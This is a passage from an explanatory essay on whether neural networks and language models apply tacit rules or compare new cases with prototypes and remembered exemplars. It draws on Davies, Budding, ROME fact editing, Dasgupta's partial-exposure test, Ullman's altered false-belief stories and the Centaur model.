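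Some rules are easier to tell apart than the ones Quine worried about, which give the same answer in every case. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, imagines a network that correctly sorts pictures of cats and dogs. It might be using the ears (pointed for cats, floppy for dogs) or the pupils (slits for cats, round for dogs). A picture of a floppy-eared animal with slit pupils would distinguish these rules, because the ear rule classifies it as a dog and the pupil rule as a cat.

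### Davies's conditions for a tacit rule

Martin Davies answered Quine by looking at what goes on inside the system. In a 1990 paper he set out a three-point scale. The lowest point is mere conformity, where the system's behaviour fits the rule, whatever the cause. The highest is an explicit rule, written in a form that the system looks up and applies. Older expert systems such as Cyc had explicit rules, in a database that programmers filled by hand. Tacit rules are in between. A tacit rule is not written down anywhere in the system, but a single internal mechanism matches it and produces all the behaviour that the rule covers.

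The single rule about belief and desire describes the same behaviour as the pair of rules, one for people who want the apple and one for people who avoid it, but the two descriptions suggest different mechanisms. If one mechanism handles everybody, damaging it should spoil the predictions for both groups. If each group has its own mechanism, damaging one could spoil the predictions about avoiders and leave the others intact. Damaging the network can therefore give evidence for one description over the other, even when both fit its normal predictions.

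Budding explains Davies's conditions with a toy network that completes sentences about tourist attractions. Its inputs are phrases like "to see the Eiffel Tower, I need to go to", and its outputs are "Paris" and "Berlin". For the network to have a tacit rule that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, it has to meet three conditions:

- **Semantic description.** The inputs and outputs have to represent something, so that we can say which inputs have something in common. Here several differently worded inputs concern the location of the Eiffel Tower.
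- **Causal systematicity.** One mechanism inside the network has to take all of those inputs to "Paris". Davies calls this mechanism a causal common factor. Another mechanism does the same for the Brandenburg Gate.
- **Syntactic structure.** The inputs about the Eiffel Tower must share some physical property, such as a unit that is active for all of them, which sends them to that mechanism. ("Syntactic" has nothing to do with grammar here.)

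A network that had memorised every sentence separately would give the same answers as one that relies on a common factor. Researchers can tell the two networks apart by altering their internals. Altering the common factor changes the answer to every question about where the Eiffel Tower is, while altering whatever stores one memorised sentence changes the answer to that sentence but not to its paraphrases.

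When a network models people, the inputs with something in common might be all the questions whose answers depend on where Anna believes the apple is, such as which box she will open, what she will say if Ben asks where her apple is, and whether she will be surprised to find the left-hand box empty. The network has a candidate for a tacit rule about belief if it answers all these questions through one mechanism, so that changing the mechanism changes every answer to fit a different belief.

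Davies himself didn't think that networks of the usual kind could have tacit rules, because he thought they lacked the syntactic structure that such rules require. In an ordinary computer program, the symbol for coffee is the same wherever it occurs. In a network that represents things by patterns of activation over many units, the pattern for coffee in "drinking coffee" probably differs from the pattern in "a cup of coffee", because the context affects it. If the inputs about coffee share no single property, nothing guarantees that they all go to the same mechanism. Davies concluded that it would be only approximately true to say that such a network has tacit rules.

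One could accept this and still find the rules useful. *Connectionism, competence, and explanation* (1990) calls one such view "Newtonian" and credits it to the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky. On this view, a theory stated in rules describes an idealised part of what the network does, but no rules in the network, even tacit ones, produce that behaviour. The paper contrasts this with a "rogue" view, on which there are two systems, or two aspects of one system, and one of them contains what the theory lays out. A language model could fit the rogue view if one part computed people's beliefs in a uniform way while the rest supplied the usual endings of familiar stories.

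Davies's conditions oddly put an ordinary network with shifting patterns at the same level as a look-up table that lists every question with its answer. Both count as mere conformity, because neither has a common factor. Yet the table can't answer a question that isn't on its list, while the network often gives a sensible answer, because the new question produces a pattern close to those for old ones. So failing Davies's test doesn't mean that a network has merely memorised its examples. It might be using resemblance, as Churchland thought.

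Passing the test doesn't rule out resemblance either. Suppose a network has a pattern of activation for the typical deceived owner, and uses that pattern to make its prediction for every story about a deceived owner. The pattern is then a causal common factor, but it is still a prototype. A prototype responds less strongly as stories become less typical, until another prototype takes over, whereas a rule applies in full to any story that meets its conditions. To tell which they have found, researchers need to know whether the mechanism still responds in full to a strange story in which somebody has a false belief.

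### Budding's reply and the evidence from editing facts

Budding accepts the conditions of semantic description and causal systematicity, but argues that Davies asked for too much in requiring all the relevant inputs to share an identical property. A language model first turns each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and training places words with similar meanings near each other. If the network processes similar inputs in the same way because their embeddings are close together, they engage a common mechanism without sharing any one property exactly, and Budding thinks that is enough for a tacit rule.

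This seems right about the coffee. If two patterns differ slightly but have the same effects, it would be pedantic to deny that they belong to one mechanism. But nearness comes in degrees, and the weaker condition makes tacit rules look more like prototypes. Nearness can also mislead when the task is to predict people. The stories with and without Anna's glance through the window are worded almost identically but need opposite answers. Whatever puts similar words near each other won't separate these stories by itself. Later layers have to do that, so one would have to look there for a rule about belief.

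Whether the inputs really reach a common mechanism is an empirical matter. Budding relies here on work that Kevin Meng and colleagues published in 2022 on how language models store facts. They began with a method called causal tracing:

1. Give the model a prompt that it completes correctly, such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in".
2. Corrupt its activations so that it no longer answers "Paris".
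3. Put the original activations back, a few at a time, and see which ones bring the right answer back.

The activations that mattered most were in the MLPs (multilayer perceptrons) of certain middle layers. An MLP is the part of a layer that processes each token separately. Meng and colleagues suggested that it works like a store of keys and values. The key is the pattern of activation that has formed for the subject by its last token ("Tower"), and the value is a pattern carrying information about the subject, such as its location.

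Their second method, rank-one model editing (ROME), changes the weights so that the same key brings up a different value. After one edit, the model answered "Rome" when asked where the Eiffel Tower was. Another edit placed the tower in Berlin, and the model then stated that one passes the Brandenburg Gate on the way there. On Davies's account, one would expect this if the edit had altered a mechanism shared by many questions about the tower. Meng and colleagues measured generalisation (whether the new answer also appears for paraphrases of the prompt) and specificity (whether answers about other things stay the same). Budding describes generalisation as high and specificity as relatively high, and concludes that the MLP functions as a kind of causal common factor.

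A simplified version of the edit shows where this spread can come from. Let *W* be the table of weights that turns a key *k* into a value *v*, so that *Wk* = *v*. The smallest change to *W* that makes *k* produce a new value *v*\* instead gives

new *W* = *W* + (*v*\* − *v*)*k*ᵀ / (*k* · *k*)

where *k*ᵀ is the key written as a row and the dot has the same meaning as in the sonar example. For any other key *q*, the value changes by

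(*v*\* − *v*) × (*q* · *k*) / (*k* · *k*)

If *q* is the same as *k*, the fraction is 1 and the whole edit takes effect. If *q* has nothing in common with *k*, the fraction is 0 and the value stays the same. If the fraction is 0.9, nine-tenths of the edit gets through. (The real ROME also takes account of the keys that the layer usually receives, so as to disturb other facts less.)

So in this layer the edit affects other prompts more strongly the more their keys resemble the edited one. Different sentences that name the Eiffel Tower are likely to produce similar keys, and they all get something close to the new value. That is good evidence that the model doesn't store each sentence about the tower separately. It is much weaker evidence for a rule over a prototype, because a new value attached to a prototype would also affect similar cases, and its effect would weaken as they became less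 similar. The evidence for a rule would be stronger if an edit took full effect on a prompt that identified the tower without naming it and had a quite different key.

The facts that Meng and colleagues edited also differ from a principle about people. "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" concerns a single object. Budding treats it as a rule because it governs many different inputs, and in that sense it is one. But Churchland's law about action covers any desire. A layer that looks up a value for each familiar subject could hold a vast number of facts and still be unable to handle a desire that did not appear in training.

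### How far an edit spreads, and what that tells us

Budding is cautious about how much the editing results prove, because a fully systematic model would score 100% on both generalisation and specificity, and this model does so on neither. Some edits fail to carry over to paraphrases, and some change answers about unrelated things. Those edits may have missed the common factor, or the common factors in a network may not have clear boundaries. Units in a large network often serve several unrelated functions, so a change meant for one fact can alter others, and in the worst case the network loses much of what it had learned.

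Paraphrases also don't test most of what follows from a fact. If the Eiffel Tower is in Berlin, then it is in Germany, it is not far from the Brandenburg Gate, and a visitor from Paris has to travel to see it. The sentence about walking past the Brandenburg Gate suggests that an edit can sometimes carry over to such consequences, but one example doesn't show how often. For beliefs, the consequences would matter most. If an edit made a model answer "in the right-hand box" whenever someone asked what Anna believes, but the model still predicted that she opens the left-hand one, the edit would have changed the model's answers about her belief but not whatever it uses to predict her actions.

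In 2023 Peter Hase and colleagues reported a more damaging result about where the facts are. They repeated the work of Meng and colleagues and found that edits in other places worked about as well as edits in the places that causal tracing had identified. Budding takes this to mean that causal tracing might not reliably find the common factor. She adds that the tracing may find only part of the mechanism, because a fact might be spread over several layers and networks often have several layers that do much the same job.

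The result by Hase and colleagues also limits what a successful edit can show. If changing any of several layers can make a model answer "Rome", then succeeding with one particular layer is no evidence that the model stored "Paris" there. The new weights may override whatever the rest of the network supplies. An edit can show that part of the network is able to control an answer, but to find out whether the network normally uses that part, researchers have to disrupt it and see which answers get worse.

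Meng and colleagues studied GPT-J, an early language model far weaker than those in use now. Budding thinks it reasonable to expect tacit rules in later models too, since they perform better, but better performance could come from a larger store of facts and typical cases or from more systematic processing. Budding's doctoral thesis, *What do language models know when they know language?* (2025), examines in more detail what a good intervention would require, using the philosopher James Woodward's theory of causal explanation. She assesses two editing and tracing methods there and finds convincing but preliminary evidence that at least one of them identifies tacit knowledge.

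### Prototypes and exemplars as formulas

Prototype and exemplar models are easier to pin down than tacit rules, because each comes down to a short formula. Describe a situation by a list of numbers *x*, and suppose that people in *n* past situations, *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, all did action *A*. The prototype for *A* is their average:

*m*_A = (*x*₁ + *x*₂ + … + *x*ₙ) / *n*

A prototype model measures the distance from the new situation to the average for each action, and predicts the action whose average is closest. The distance is usually the ordinary straight-line one,

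d(*x*, *m*) = √( (first entry of *x* − first entry of *m*)² + (second entry of *x* − second entry of *m*)² + … )

An exemplar model keeps the past situations separate. It works out how similar the new situation is to each of them, and adds up the similarities for each action:

S_A(*x*) = exp(−*c* × d(*x*, *x*₁)) + exp(−*c* × d(*x*, *x*₂)) + … + exp(−*c* × d(*x*, *x*ₙ))

The similarity is 1 when two situations are identical and shrinks towards 0 as they get further apart. The positive number *c* sets how fast it shrinks. With a large *c* only the closest memories count, and with a very small *c* they all count almost equally. When there are two possible actions, *A* and *B*, the predicted chance of *A* is

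S_A(*x*) / ( S_A(*x*) + S_B(*x*) )

In the earlier example with two boxes, some people want the apple, others want to avoid it, and everyone has to open one box. Let *D* be +1 for someone who wants the apple and −1 for someone who wants to avoid it. Let *B* be +1 for someone who believes the apple is in the left-hand box and −1 for someone who believes it is in the right-hand box. People who act on their beliefs and desires open the left-hand box exactly when *D* × *B* is +1.

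| *D* | *B* | *D* × *B* | Box the person opens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| +1 (wants it) | +1 (thinks it is on the left) | +1 | left |
| −1 (avoids it) | −1 (thinks it is on the right) | +1 | left |
| +1 (wants it) | −1 (thinks it is on the right) | −1 | right |
| −1 (avoids it) | +1 (thinks it is on the left) | −1 | right |

A model with one prototype for each action fails here. The people who open the left-hand box are at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the average of those points is (0, 0). The people who open the right-hand box are at (1, −1) and (−1, 1), and their average is (0, 0) as well. Everybody is √2 away from both prototypes, so the model can only guess. (Since a comparison with two averages amounts to a weighted sum and a threshold, this is the same limitation that stopped a network with only inputs and an output from predicting Anna.)

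Using two prototypes for each action solves the problem. The left-hand box gets one for people who want the apple and think it is on the left, and another for people who avoid it and think it is on the right. The right-hand box gets the other two combinations. Every person is then at distance 0 from a correct prototype and at least 2 from any wrong one.

An exemplar model also succeeds. For someone at (1, 1), the remembered cases of opening the left-hand box are at distances 0 and 2√2, and the cases of opening the right-hand box are both at distance 2. If *c* is 1, the sums are

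left: 1 + exp(−2.83) = 1.06

right: exp(−2) + exp(−2) = 0.27

so the model gives the left-hand box a chance of 1.06/1.33, or about 80%. With *c* at 2 this goes up to 96%.

So the failure of single prototypes here doesn't count against prototypes in general. But the successful models need a separate entry for each combination of belief and desire. With ten two-valued factors, that would mean 2¹⁰ = 1,024 entries, even if the answer depends only on their product.

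### When a rule builds what a prototype reads

Suppose now that the network has a hidden unit, *H*, whose activation is *D* × *B*. *H* is +1 for everyone who opens the left-hand box and −1 for everyone who opens the right-hand box, so these are also the two averages. Each new person is at distance 0 from the average for the box they open and 2 from the other, so one prototype for each action is enough again.

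This network uses a rule and a pair of prototypes. The rule combines belief and desire in the same way for everybody, and the prototypes turn the result into an action. The network gets all four kinds of people right because the rule makes people who want the apple and people who avoid it come out alike whenever they are about to open the same box. If we looked only at *H*, we would find two clusters with a typical point in each, as Churchland found in the sonar network, and we might conclude that the network predicts people by recognising types, which is true only of its last step. Clusters in a network's hidden layers therefore can't settle the dispute until we know how the network computes the numbers that form them.

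The answer can change again in the layer before *H*. The simple units described earlier can't multiply, so they have to build *H* from two units that each respond to just one row of the table, as the small network for Anna's story built its output. Here, one unit responds when *D* + *B* is greater than 1 and the other when *D* + *B* is less than −1. The apparent rule at *H* then looks like a pair of stored cases.

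Davies's test gives different results at the two levels. Forcing *H* to −1 makes the network predict the right-hand box for everyone, so its predictions are wrong for both kinds of people who open the left-hand box. Switching off the unit for people who avoid the apple and think it is on the right changes the prediction only for them. There is therefore a causal common factor at *H* but not just below it. Anyone who says that a network has a tacit rule has to say which part of the network and which range of cases they mean.

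In-between cases, such as people with a weak desire or a doubtful belief, can't show whether a network follows the rule of multiplying desire by belief or stores all four prototypes, because both methods predict the same box. Let *D* and *B* take any values between −1 and +1. Someone with *D* = 0.3 and *B* = −0.8 wants the apple a little and is fairly sure it is on the right. The product is −0.24, which is negative, so the rule predicts the right-hand box. The closest prototype is (1, −1), which also gives the right-hand box. The two methods agree everywhere else too, because the closest prototype always has the same signs as the case itself (if *D* or *B* is exactly 0, neither method gives an answer). To distinguish them, researchers have to keep some of the combinations out of the training data, so that the network has no prototype for them, or change something inside the network.

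## Testing with combinations the network has not seen

Suppose we train a network on three of the four kinds of people in the apple example, leaving out those who want to avoid the apple and think it is on the right. If the network multiplies desire by belief, it will predict that these people open the left-hand box. If it relies on resemblance instead, it will predict the right-hand box, because the two closest kinds (at distance 2) both open that box, and the only kind that opens the left-hand box is further away (at 2√2).

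A network that gets the missing people right probably isn't comparing them with the kinds it has seen. We can conclude less from a wrong answer, because the three remaining kinds also fit another rule, that people open the left-hand box only if they want the apple and think it is there. A network that learned this rule would also get the missing people wrong, answering that they open the right-hand box.

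In *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems*, Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths (2022) devised a test that makes such failures more informative. They trained the same kind of system on several selections of data and compared how well it handled one combination of features that none of the selections contained.

### Three training sets and one test

One example uses coloured shapes with invented names. Green objects are "daxes" and purple objects are "feps", whatever their shape. The learner never sees a green circle during training, but at the end has to name one, and the right answer is "dax".

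| Condition | Training objects | Learner that uses a rule | Learner that compares all features |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cue conflict | green diamond (dax), purple circle (fep) | depends on which feature it picks | undecided |
| Zero shot | green diamond (dax), purple diamond (fep) | dax | dax |
| Partial exposure | green diamond (dax), purple diamond (fep), purple circle (fep) | dax | undecided |

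In the cue-conflict condition, colour and shape predict the name equally well, so the answer shows which one the learner picks up more easily. People tend to go by shape and would call the green circle a fep. In the zero-shot condition, all the training objects have the same shape. The green circle shares its colour with the dax and nothing with the fep, so both kinds of learner should correctly call it a dax.

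Partial exposure adds a purple circle. Now there are feps of both shapes, which a rule learner takes as evidence that only colour matters. A learner that compares all the features finds that the green circle has the colour of a dax and the shape of a fep, and can't decide. The measure is therefore

reliance on similarity = accuracy in zero shot − accuracy in partial exposure

A rule learner should score 0. The subtraction matters because a learner might get the green circle wrong only because it can't tell green from purple or has trouble with circles, in which case it would also do badly in zero shot. Dasgupta and colleagues also kept the training sets the same size and made half of each set daxes, so that a learner couldn't favour "fep" because feps were more common.

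In this test, a learner counts as following a rule only if it uses as few features as it can. The objects in partial exposure also fit the rule "daxes are green and not circles". A learner that had adopted this rule would call the green circle a fep and score high for similarity, even though it was following a needlessly complicated rule.

### Points, film reviews and faces

Dasgupta and colleagues first tried the measure on systems whose method they already knew. The data were points in four clusters at the corners of a square, and a point's class depended only on its horizontal position. A logistic regression, which adds up the weighted coordinates and so draws a straight boundary, scored 0. A Gaussian process, which predicts a point's class from nearby training points, scored high. A neural network with two hidden units scored between the two, and networks with more hidden units scored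 higher. In cue conflict, all three were exactly at chance because neither coordinate is easier to learn than the other.

The regression no longer scored 0 once it had the product of the two coordinates as an extra input. The extra input allowed the regression to treat one corner of the square as an exception, and it partly did so, although nothing in the training data required an exception. Adding a penalty that pushes unnecessary weights to zero brought the score back to 0.

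The second experiment used film reviews from the website IMDb. A small network that reads text in order had to judge whether a review was positive or negative. The irrelevant feature was whether the review contained the word "film", which appears in about half of the positive reviews and half of the negative ones. Suppose the reviews held out of training are the positive ones with "film". After training on reviews without the word, the network classified 84% of the held-out reviews correctly. When the training also included negative reviews with "film", it classified 30.1% correctly, a difference of 54 percentage points.

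In cue conflict the network went by sentiment only 19.7% of the time, well below chance, so it was not just undecided between two resemblances. The word "film" is much easier to pick up than the sentiment of a whole review, so some of the 0.54 must come from that difference.

The third experiment helps separate the two effects. It used CelebA, a large collection of face photographs labelled for 40 attributes, such as "male" and "mouth open". Dasgupta and colleagues trained image networks of many sizes on six pairs of attributes, some of them much harder to learn than others. The score was higher when the irrelevant attribute was the easier one, but stayed above 0 even when the two were equally easy. The size of the network made no difference.

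Blond men are rare in CelebA, so Dasgupta and colleagues used them as a realistic held-out combination. A network learning to recognise men correctly identified 75.1% of blond men after training on non-blond men and women, but only 60.2% when the training data also included blond women. For a network learning to recognise blond hair, accuracy on blond men fell from 68.2% to 49.8% when the training data also included men with other hair colours.

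In partial exposure, all the training reviews with "film" are negative, and the correlation between the word and the sentiment is 0.58. These networks may have learned only that correlation. To test this, Dasgupta and colleagues trained networks on other mixtures with the same correlation and found that accuracy was close to the zero-shot level. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because with half the examples in each class, any other mixture with a correlation of 0.58 has to include some of the held-out combination. In the face experiment, a quarter of the training examples in the relevant class were of this kind. Those networks may have done better because they had been trained on the combination used in the test.

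### What transformers learn from weights and from context

A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, can use information from both its weights and its context, meaning the text or other input it is given. Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) ran the partial-exposure test on both in *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights*.

Each item was a string of 64 numbers, with one feature in the first half (A or B) and another in the second (W or X). Items AX and AW had one label and BW had another, and the network had to label BX. The first half determines the label, so BX should get the same label as BW, but overall BX resembles AX and BW equally. A third label, with its own examples, made it possible to distinguish indecision between two labels from random guessing.

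When a small transformer learned the labels through training, it always gave BX the label the rule predicts. When it learned them from 12 labelled items in its context, it gave the two labels equally often. So the same kind of network used a rule for labels stored in its weights and resemblance for labels given in its context.

Chan and colleagues then tested a language model with 70 billion weights, using words for colours and shapes as the features and nonsense words as labels. The model relied on the feature that predicted the label more than resemblance alone would explain, but not completely. A model with 7 billion weights did so less, and one with 1 billion hardly at all. The researchers suggest that large models learn to do this from language, which has a lot of rule-like structure. In support of this, a small transformer trained on sequences that required a rule later used rules in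 context. They couldn't test what the large models had stored in their weights, because they would have needed to control the training data.

The film and face networks also learned through their weights, but they relied heavily on resemblance, so learning through weights does not necessarily produce rules. One likely reason for the difference is that the small transformers received the two features in separate blocks of numbers, while the other networks had to find the features in words or pixels. A network that predicts people's behaviour from stories must also work out what Anna believes from the words, because its input has no separate number for her belief.

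Work on larger models also doesn't fit a simple division between rules and prototypes. Lampinen, Chaudhry and McClelland (2025) note in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* that a fine-tuned language model may fail to reverse a relation it has learned, or to draw a simple conclusion from it. They found that models can generalise more flexibly when the same information is in their context, and that adding inferences made in context to the fine-tuning data improves the fine-tuned model's generalisation.

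Arithmetic allows a stricter version of the test, because researchers can remove a whole group of neighbouring cases. *Case-Based or Rule-Based* (2024) trains transformers on sums such as *a* + *b* but leaves out a square block of pairs. In the version that *Reasoning is Periodicity?* (2025) describes, the block contains 441 of about 10,000 pairs, and every number in it still appears elsewhere in training. The transformers failed on the missing pairs, which a network that had learned to add should have handled easily. *Case-Based or Rule-Based* also reports that training on sums of up to five digits carried over to sums of up to twelve when the rules of addition were in the prompt and the model had to recite and apply them step by step. In that case the model was using an explicit rule that it could look up in the prompt.

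The answer can change during training. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026), a transformer predicts the next symbol in sequences from a fixed set of random sources. It can estimate the probabilities from the sequence itself, which also works for new sources, or identify which of the training sources produced the sequence. With an intermediate number of sources, the network first used the general method and later switched to identifying memorised sources, so a test run only at the end of training would miss the earlier generalisation.

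### Umbrellas and briefcases

The same design could easily be used to study predictions of human behaviour, although none of these experiments does so. Suppose a person takes an umbrella exactly when they believe it will rain, whether or not they are carrying a briefcase. The held-out case is a person who believes it will rain and is carrying a briefcase.

In the zero-shot condition, the training data contains believers, who take umbrellas, and non-believers, who don't. Nobody has a briefcase. The partial-exposure condition adds non-believers with briefcases, who don't take umbrellas either. In both conditions, a network that uses the rule about belief predicts an umbrella with probability 1 for the held-out case, a believer with a briefcase.

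For the exemplar model, let the distance between two people be the number of features on which they differ (the "city-block" distance), and let *c* be 1. A believer without a briefcase differs from the test case in one feature, so the similarity is exp(−1) = 0.368. A non-believer without a briefcase differs in two, which gives exp(−2) = 0.135, and one with a briefcase differs in one, which gives 0.368 again. Averaging the similarities within each category, as is appropriate when half the training cases take umbrellas, we get

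zero shot: 0.368 / (0.368 + 0.135) = 0.73

partial exposure: 0.368 / (0.368 + (0.135 + 0.368)/2) = 0.59

The prototype model gives the same answer in zero shot, because each category has only one kind of member. In partial exposure, the average person without an umbrella is a non-believer with half a briefcase, at a distance of 1.5 from the test case and so with a similarity of exp(−1.5) = 0.223:

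partial exposure: 0.368 / (0.368 + 0.223) = 0.62

| Model | Zero shot | Partial exposure | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rule | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Exemplar | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.14 |
| Prototype | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.11 |

The measure separates the rule from the two similarity models, but the gap of 0.03 between those two models is too small to be useful in practice, since a slightly different *c* would account for it. It also matters that we use probabilities, because all three models give an umbrella a probability above 0.5 in both conditions. If each model gave only its most likely answer, all three would be right every time and score 0.

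The exemplar model also scores 0 if it ignores briefcases when it works out distances. Believers are then at distance 0 from the test case and non-believers at distance 1, whether or not anybody has a briefcase, so the model gives 0.73 in both conditions. With *c* at 5, it gives 0.99 in both and is almost indistinguishable from the rule. Taylor, Cortese and colleagues (2021) raise the same problem about people in *How do we generalize?*, a review by researchers who began on opposite sides of this debate. Someone who attends to a single feature might be using a rule, or might be comparing remembered cases on that feature alone. A score of 0 therefore shows that the network has learned to ignore briefcases, but not whether it applies a rule about belief or compares remembered cases on belief alone.

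It doesn't even show that the network uses the belief. If everyone in the training data who believes it will rain is standing under dark clouds, the rule "people under dark clouds take umbrellas" predicts their behaviour just as well. One could test the network on somebody who has read a mistaken forecast of rain on a clear day. This is a cue-conflict test, with belief and weather in place of colour and shape.

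### Telling prototypes from remembered cases

To tell whether a network stores prototypes or exemplars, we need to test it on a typical case that it has never seen and an unusual one that it has seen. Psychologists test people the same way. In the experiments that Taylor and colleagues describe, volunteers learn to classify distorted versions of a pattern. They then classify those versions, some new ones, and the undistorted pattern, which they have never seen.

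Suppose that commuters differ in four ways: whether they check the forecast, wear a coat, walk to work and carry a rucksack. In the training data, four people who take umbrellas each have three of these features, with a different one missing each time. Four people who don't take umbrellas have one feature each, all different. Then there is Carl, who has none of the four and takes an umbrella anyway. Dora, who is not in the training data, has all four. With *c* at 2, the models give these chances of an umbrella:

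| | Dora (typical, new) | Carl (odd, seen in training) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prototype model | 94% | 6% |
| Exemplar model | 98% | 60% |

The prototype model gets Carl badly wrong even though he was in its training data, because he is much closer to the average person without an umbrella. The exemplar model does better because it stores his case, but this advantage depends on *c*. With *c* at 1, it gives Carl only 40%, because it puts too little weight on the exact match. Taylor and colleagues similarly suggest that poor memory for individual cases in people might look like a prototype.

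Another approach is to fit both formulas to a long run of choices and see which one leaves smaller errors. *Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning* (2025) does this with 616 choices by people and by networks, divided into 11 blocks of 56 to reveal any change of strategy with practice.

It is hard to say what counts as one remembered case in a language model. Taylor and colleagues ask whether the neighbour's dog is a single exemplar or a new one every time you meet it. A story that appears a thousand times in the training text could likewise be one case or a thousand. *Derivational Morphology Reveals Analogical Generalization in Large Language Models* (2024) provides some evidence from GPT-J. It fits a rule-based model and an analogical model, which works by resemblance to known words, to GPT-J's training data, then compares their predictions with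 GPT-J's answers on invented adjectives. The results point to analogy. They also suggest that GPT-J gives a word more influence the more often it occurs, while people count each different word once. If the same holds for stories, a network's prototype of a deceived owner would be weighted heavily towards the most frequently repeated story.

### Altered false-belief stories

Researchers testing a finished language model can't choose its training data, but they can change a detail in a familiar story so that the usual ending no longer fits. *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (Ullman, 2023) describes eight such changes. Four of them, including the transparent bag, are to the story of Sam, who finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". The other four are to a story in which John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, and Mark moves the cat to a box. GPT-3.5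 had correctly answered questions about both original stories.

| Change | What GPT-3.5 took the person to believe | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The bag is transparent | Sam: chocolate | 95% |
| Sam can't read | Sam: chocolate | 98% |
| A friend whom Sam believes has told her it is popcorn | Sam: chocolate | 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | Sam: chocolate | 87% |
| The cat's containers are transparent | John: the old place | 94% |
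| The cat sits on the containers, not in them | John: the old place | 97% |
| Mark phones John to say he will move the cat | John: the old place | 97% |
| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | Mark: the old place | 99% |

The last change is the most revealing because Mark should be as easy to reason about as John, but a model that has learned "someone comes back and looks in the wrong place" will apply this to whoever comes back. The wording is imperfect because the story also says that neither man knows what happened while they were away, which might make a reader wonder about Mark too. When asked where Mark would look, rather than what he thinks, the model gave the old place only 54%.

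The transparent bag produced a similar mismatch. GPT-3.5 assigned almost all the probability to "chocolate" as what Sam believed was in the bag. But when the story continued that she was delighted to find the bag and loved eating a food the model had to name, the most likely word was "popcorn", at 58%. If the model had used one internal record of Sam's belief for every prediction about her, its answers should have been consistent. An accidental double space in the prompt changed the second answer to "chocolate".

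Ullman argued that failures like these should outweigh a high average score. If a machine answers a hundred questions like 5 × 5 correctly and then fails completely on 213 × 261, we conclude that it has memorised a table. The comparison is only partly fair, because plenty of people who understand multiplication would get 213 × 261 wrong in their heads.

More recently, de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, tested models, including GPT-5, that write out their reasoning before they answer. These models coped consistently better with altered stories. De Haan and colleagues think the models have become more reliable at finding the right answer without acquiring a new way of reasoning about minds. If a model writes "Sam can see the popcorn, so she knows it is there" and then relies on that sentence, it is using something close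 to an explicit rule, whatever its weights contain. But models do not always base their answers on the reasoning they write.

Ullman changed one detail at a time, while the 41-model study by Trott and colleagues tested every combination of four details: whether the character saw the move, whether the last sentence used "thinks" or "looks for", which place the passage mentioned first, and which it mentioned last. This gave 16 versions of each of 12 scenarios, or 192 passages. Every passage mentioned both places twice. So a model couldn't do well by always choosing the more recent or more frequent place, or by always assuming that the character was wrong.

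The standard that 14 of the 41 models (34%) met is lenient, because a model can meet it and still pick the wrong place much of the time. Trott and colleagues separately tested seven larger models, which all met the standard, with accuracies from 57.8% to 73.4%.

Trott and colleagues also used the models to estimate how much of human behaviour word statistics could explain. Those statistics could account for the effect of "thinks", a word that often appears where a claim is doubtful or false. But people responded more strongly than any model to what the character had seen. After allowing for a model's preferences, whether the character was present still helped to predict the answers of the 613 participants. The researchers suggest that this part of the task requires keeping track of who knows what, which may be harder to learn from word statistics.

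### Passing and failing for the wrong reasons

A model can pass because the supposedly new case was in its training data. Ullman's stories have been public since 2023, so de Haan and colleagues wrote new ones on the same principles. Even an overlap of a few words may matter. *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026) followed small language models through early training and tested them on five points of grammar. The models first mastered sentences whose key phrase had appeared word for word in the training data, and only later mastered the rest. A model tested between those two points would seem to have learned the grammar when it had only learned some phrases.

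A model can also fail because it missed a word or a fact about the world. Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, changed the transparent-bag story a little at a time to see what would help. They found that models often failed because they didn't infer that someone who sees a transparent container recognises what is in it. Ullman acknowledged that misunderstanding "in" and "on" could explain some of the errors. Researchers can check for such problems by asking about the facts first, as Wimmer and Perner did with children and de Haan and colleagues did in their version of the false-belief task. For the bag story, they could ask whether Sam can see the popcorn before asking what she believes.

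People fail these tests too. Participants in the 41-model study were wrong about one time in six, on short passages with only two possible answers. In an experiment by David Shanks and Richard Darby, which Taylor and colleagues describe, volunteers learned which foods caused an allergic reaction. The hidden rule was that a pair of foods had the opposite effect to the same foods eaten separately. When given a new pair, some volunteers applied the rule, and others assumed that two harmful foods must be harmful together. If people differ like this, a single wrong answer can't show that a network handles the task differently from us, and we can't infer that it uses a rule from a human-like score, because some of the volunteers didn't use one.

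## Checking a network trained on psychology experiments

A human-like score on one task is weak evidence about how a network works, so it helps to look at Centaur, which scores well on many. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) trained it on data from 160 psychology experiments. Their paper, *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, claims that Centaur can predict and simulate behaviour in any experiment that can be described in words. Several other groups have disputed this. Most of the argument is about whether Centaur explains the human mind, but the tests on both sides also provide evidence about what Centaur has learned about people.

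### The model, the data and the score

Centaur starts from Llama 3.1 70B, a general language model from Meta with about 70 billion weights. Binz and colleagues left these weights alone and added small sets of new ones, called low-rank adapters, to its layers. Where a layer of Llama turns its input *X* into *XW*, the same layer of Centaur computes

*XW* + α*XL*₁*L*₂

Here *L*₁ and *L*₂ are narrow tables of new weights, and α sets how much they count. There are about 100 million new weights, 0.15% of the number of old ones. That is roughly ten for every choice in the data, so the size of the adapters doesn't rule out a large store of typical cases.

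Binz and colleagues' dataset, Psych-101, covers 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 people. Each text records one person's whole session, starting with the instructions and then giving what the person saw, which key they pressed and what happened on each trial. In one experiment, people choose between a lottery that pays 4 points with a probability of 80% and another that pays 3 points for certain. Other experiments involve slot machines, memory for letters, or predicting the weather from cards. Training made one pass through the data and adjusted the model only for its predictions of the tokens that record a person's choice.

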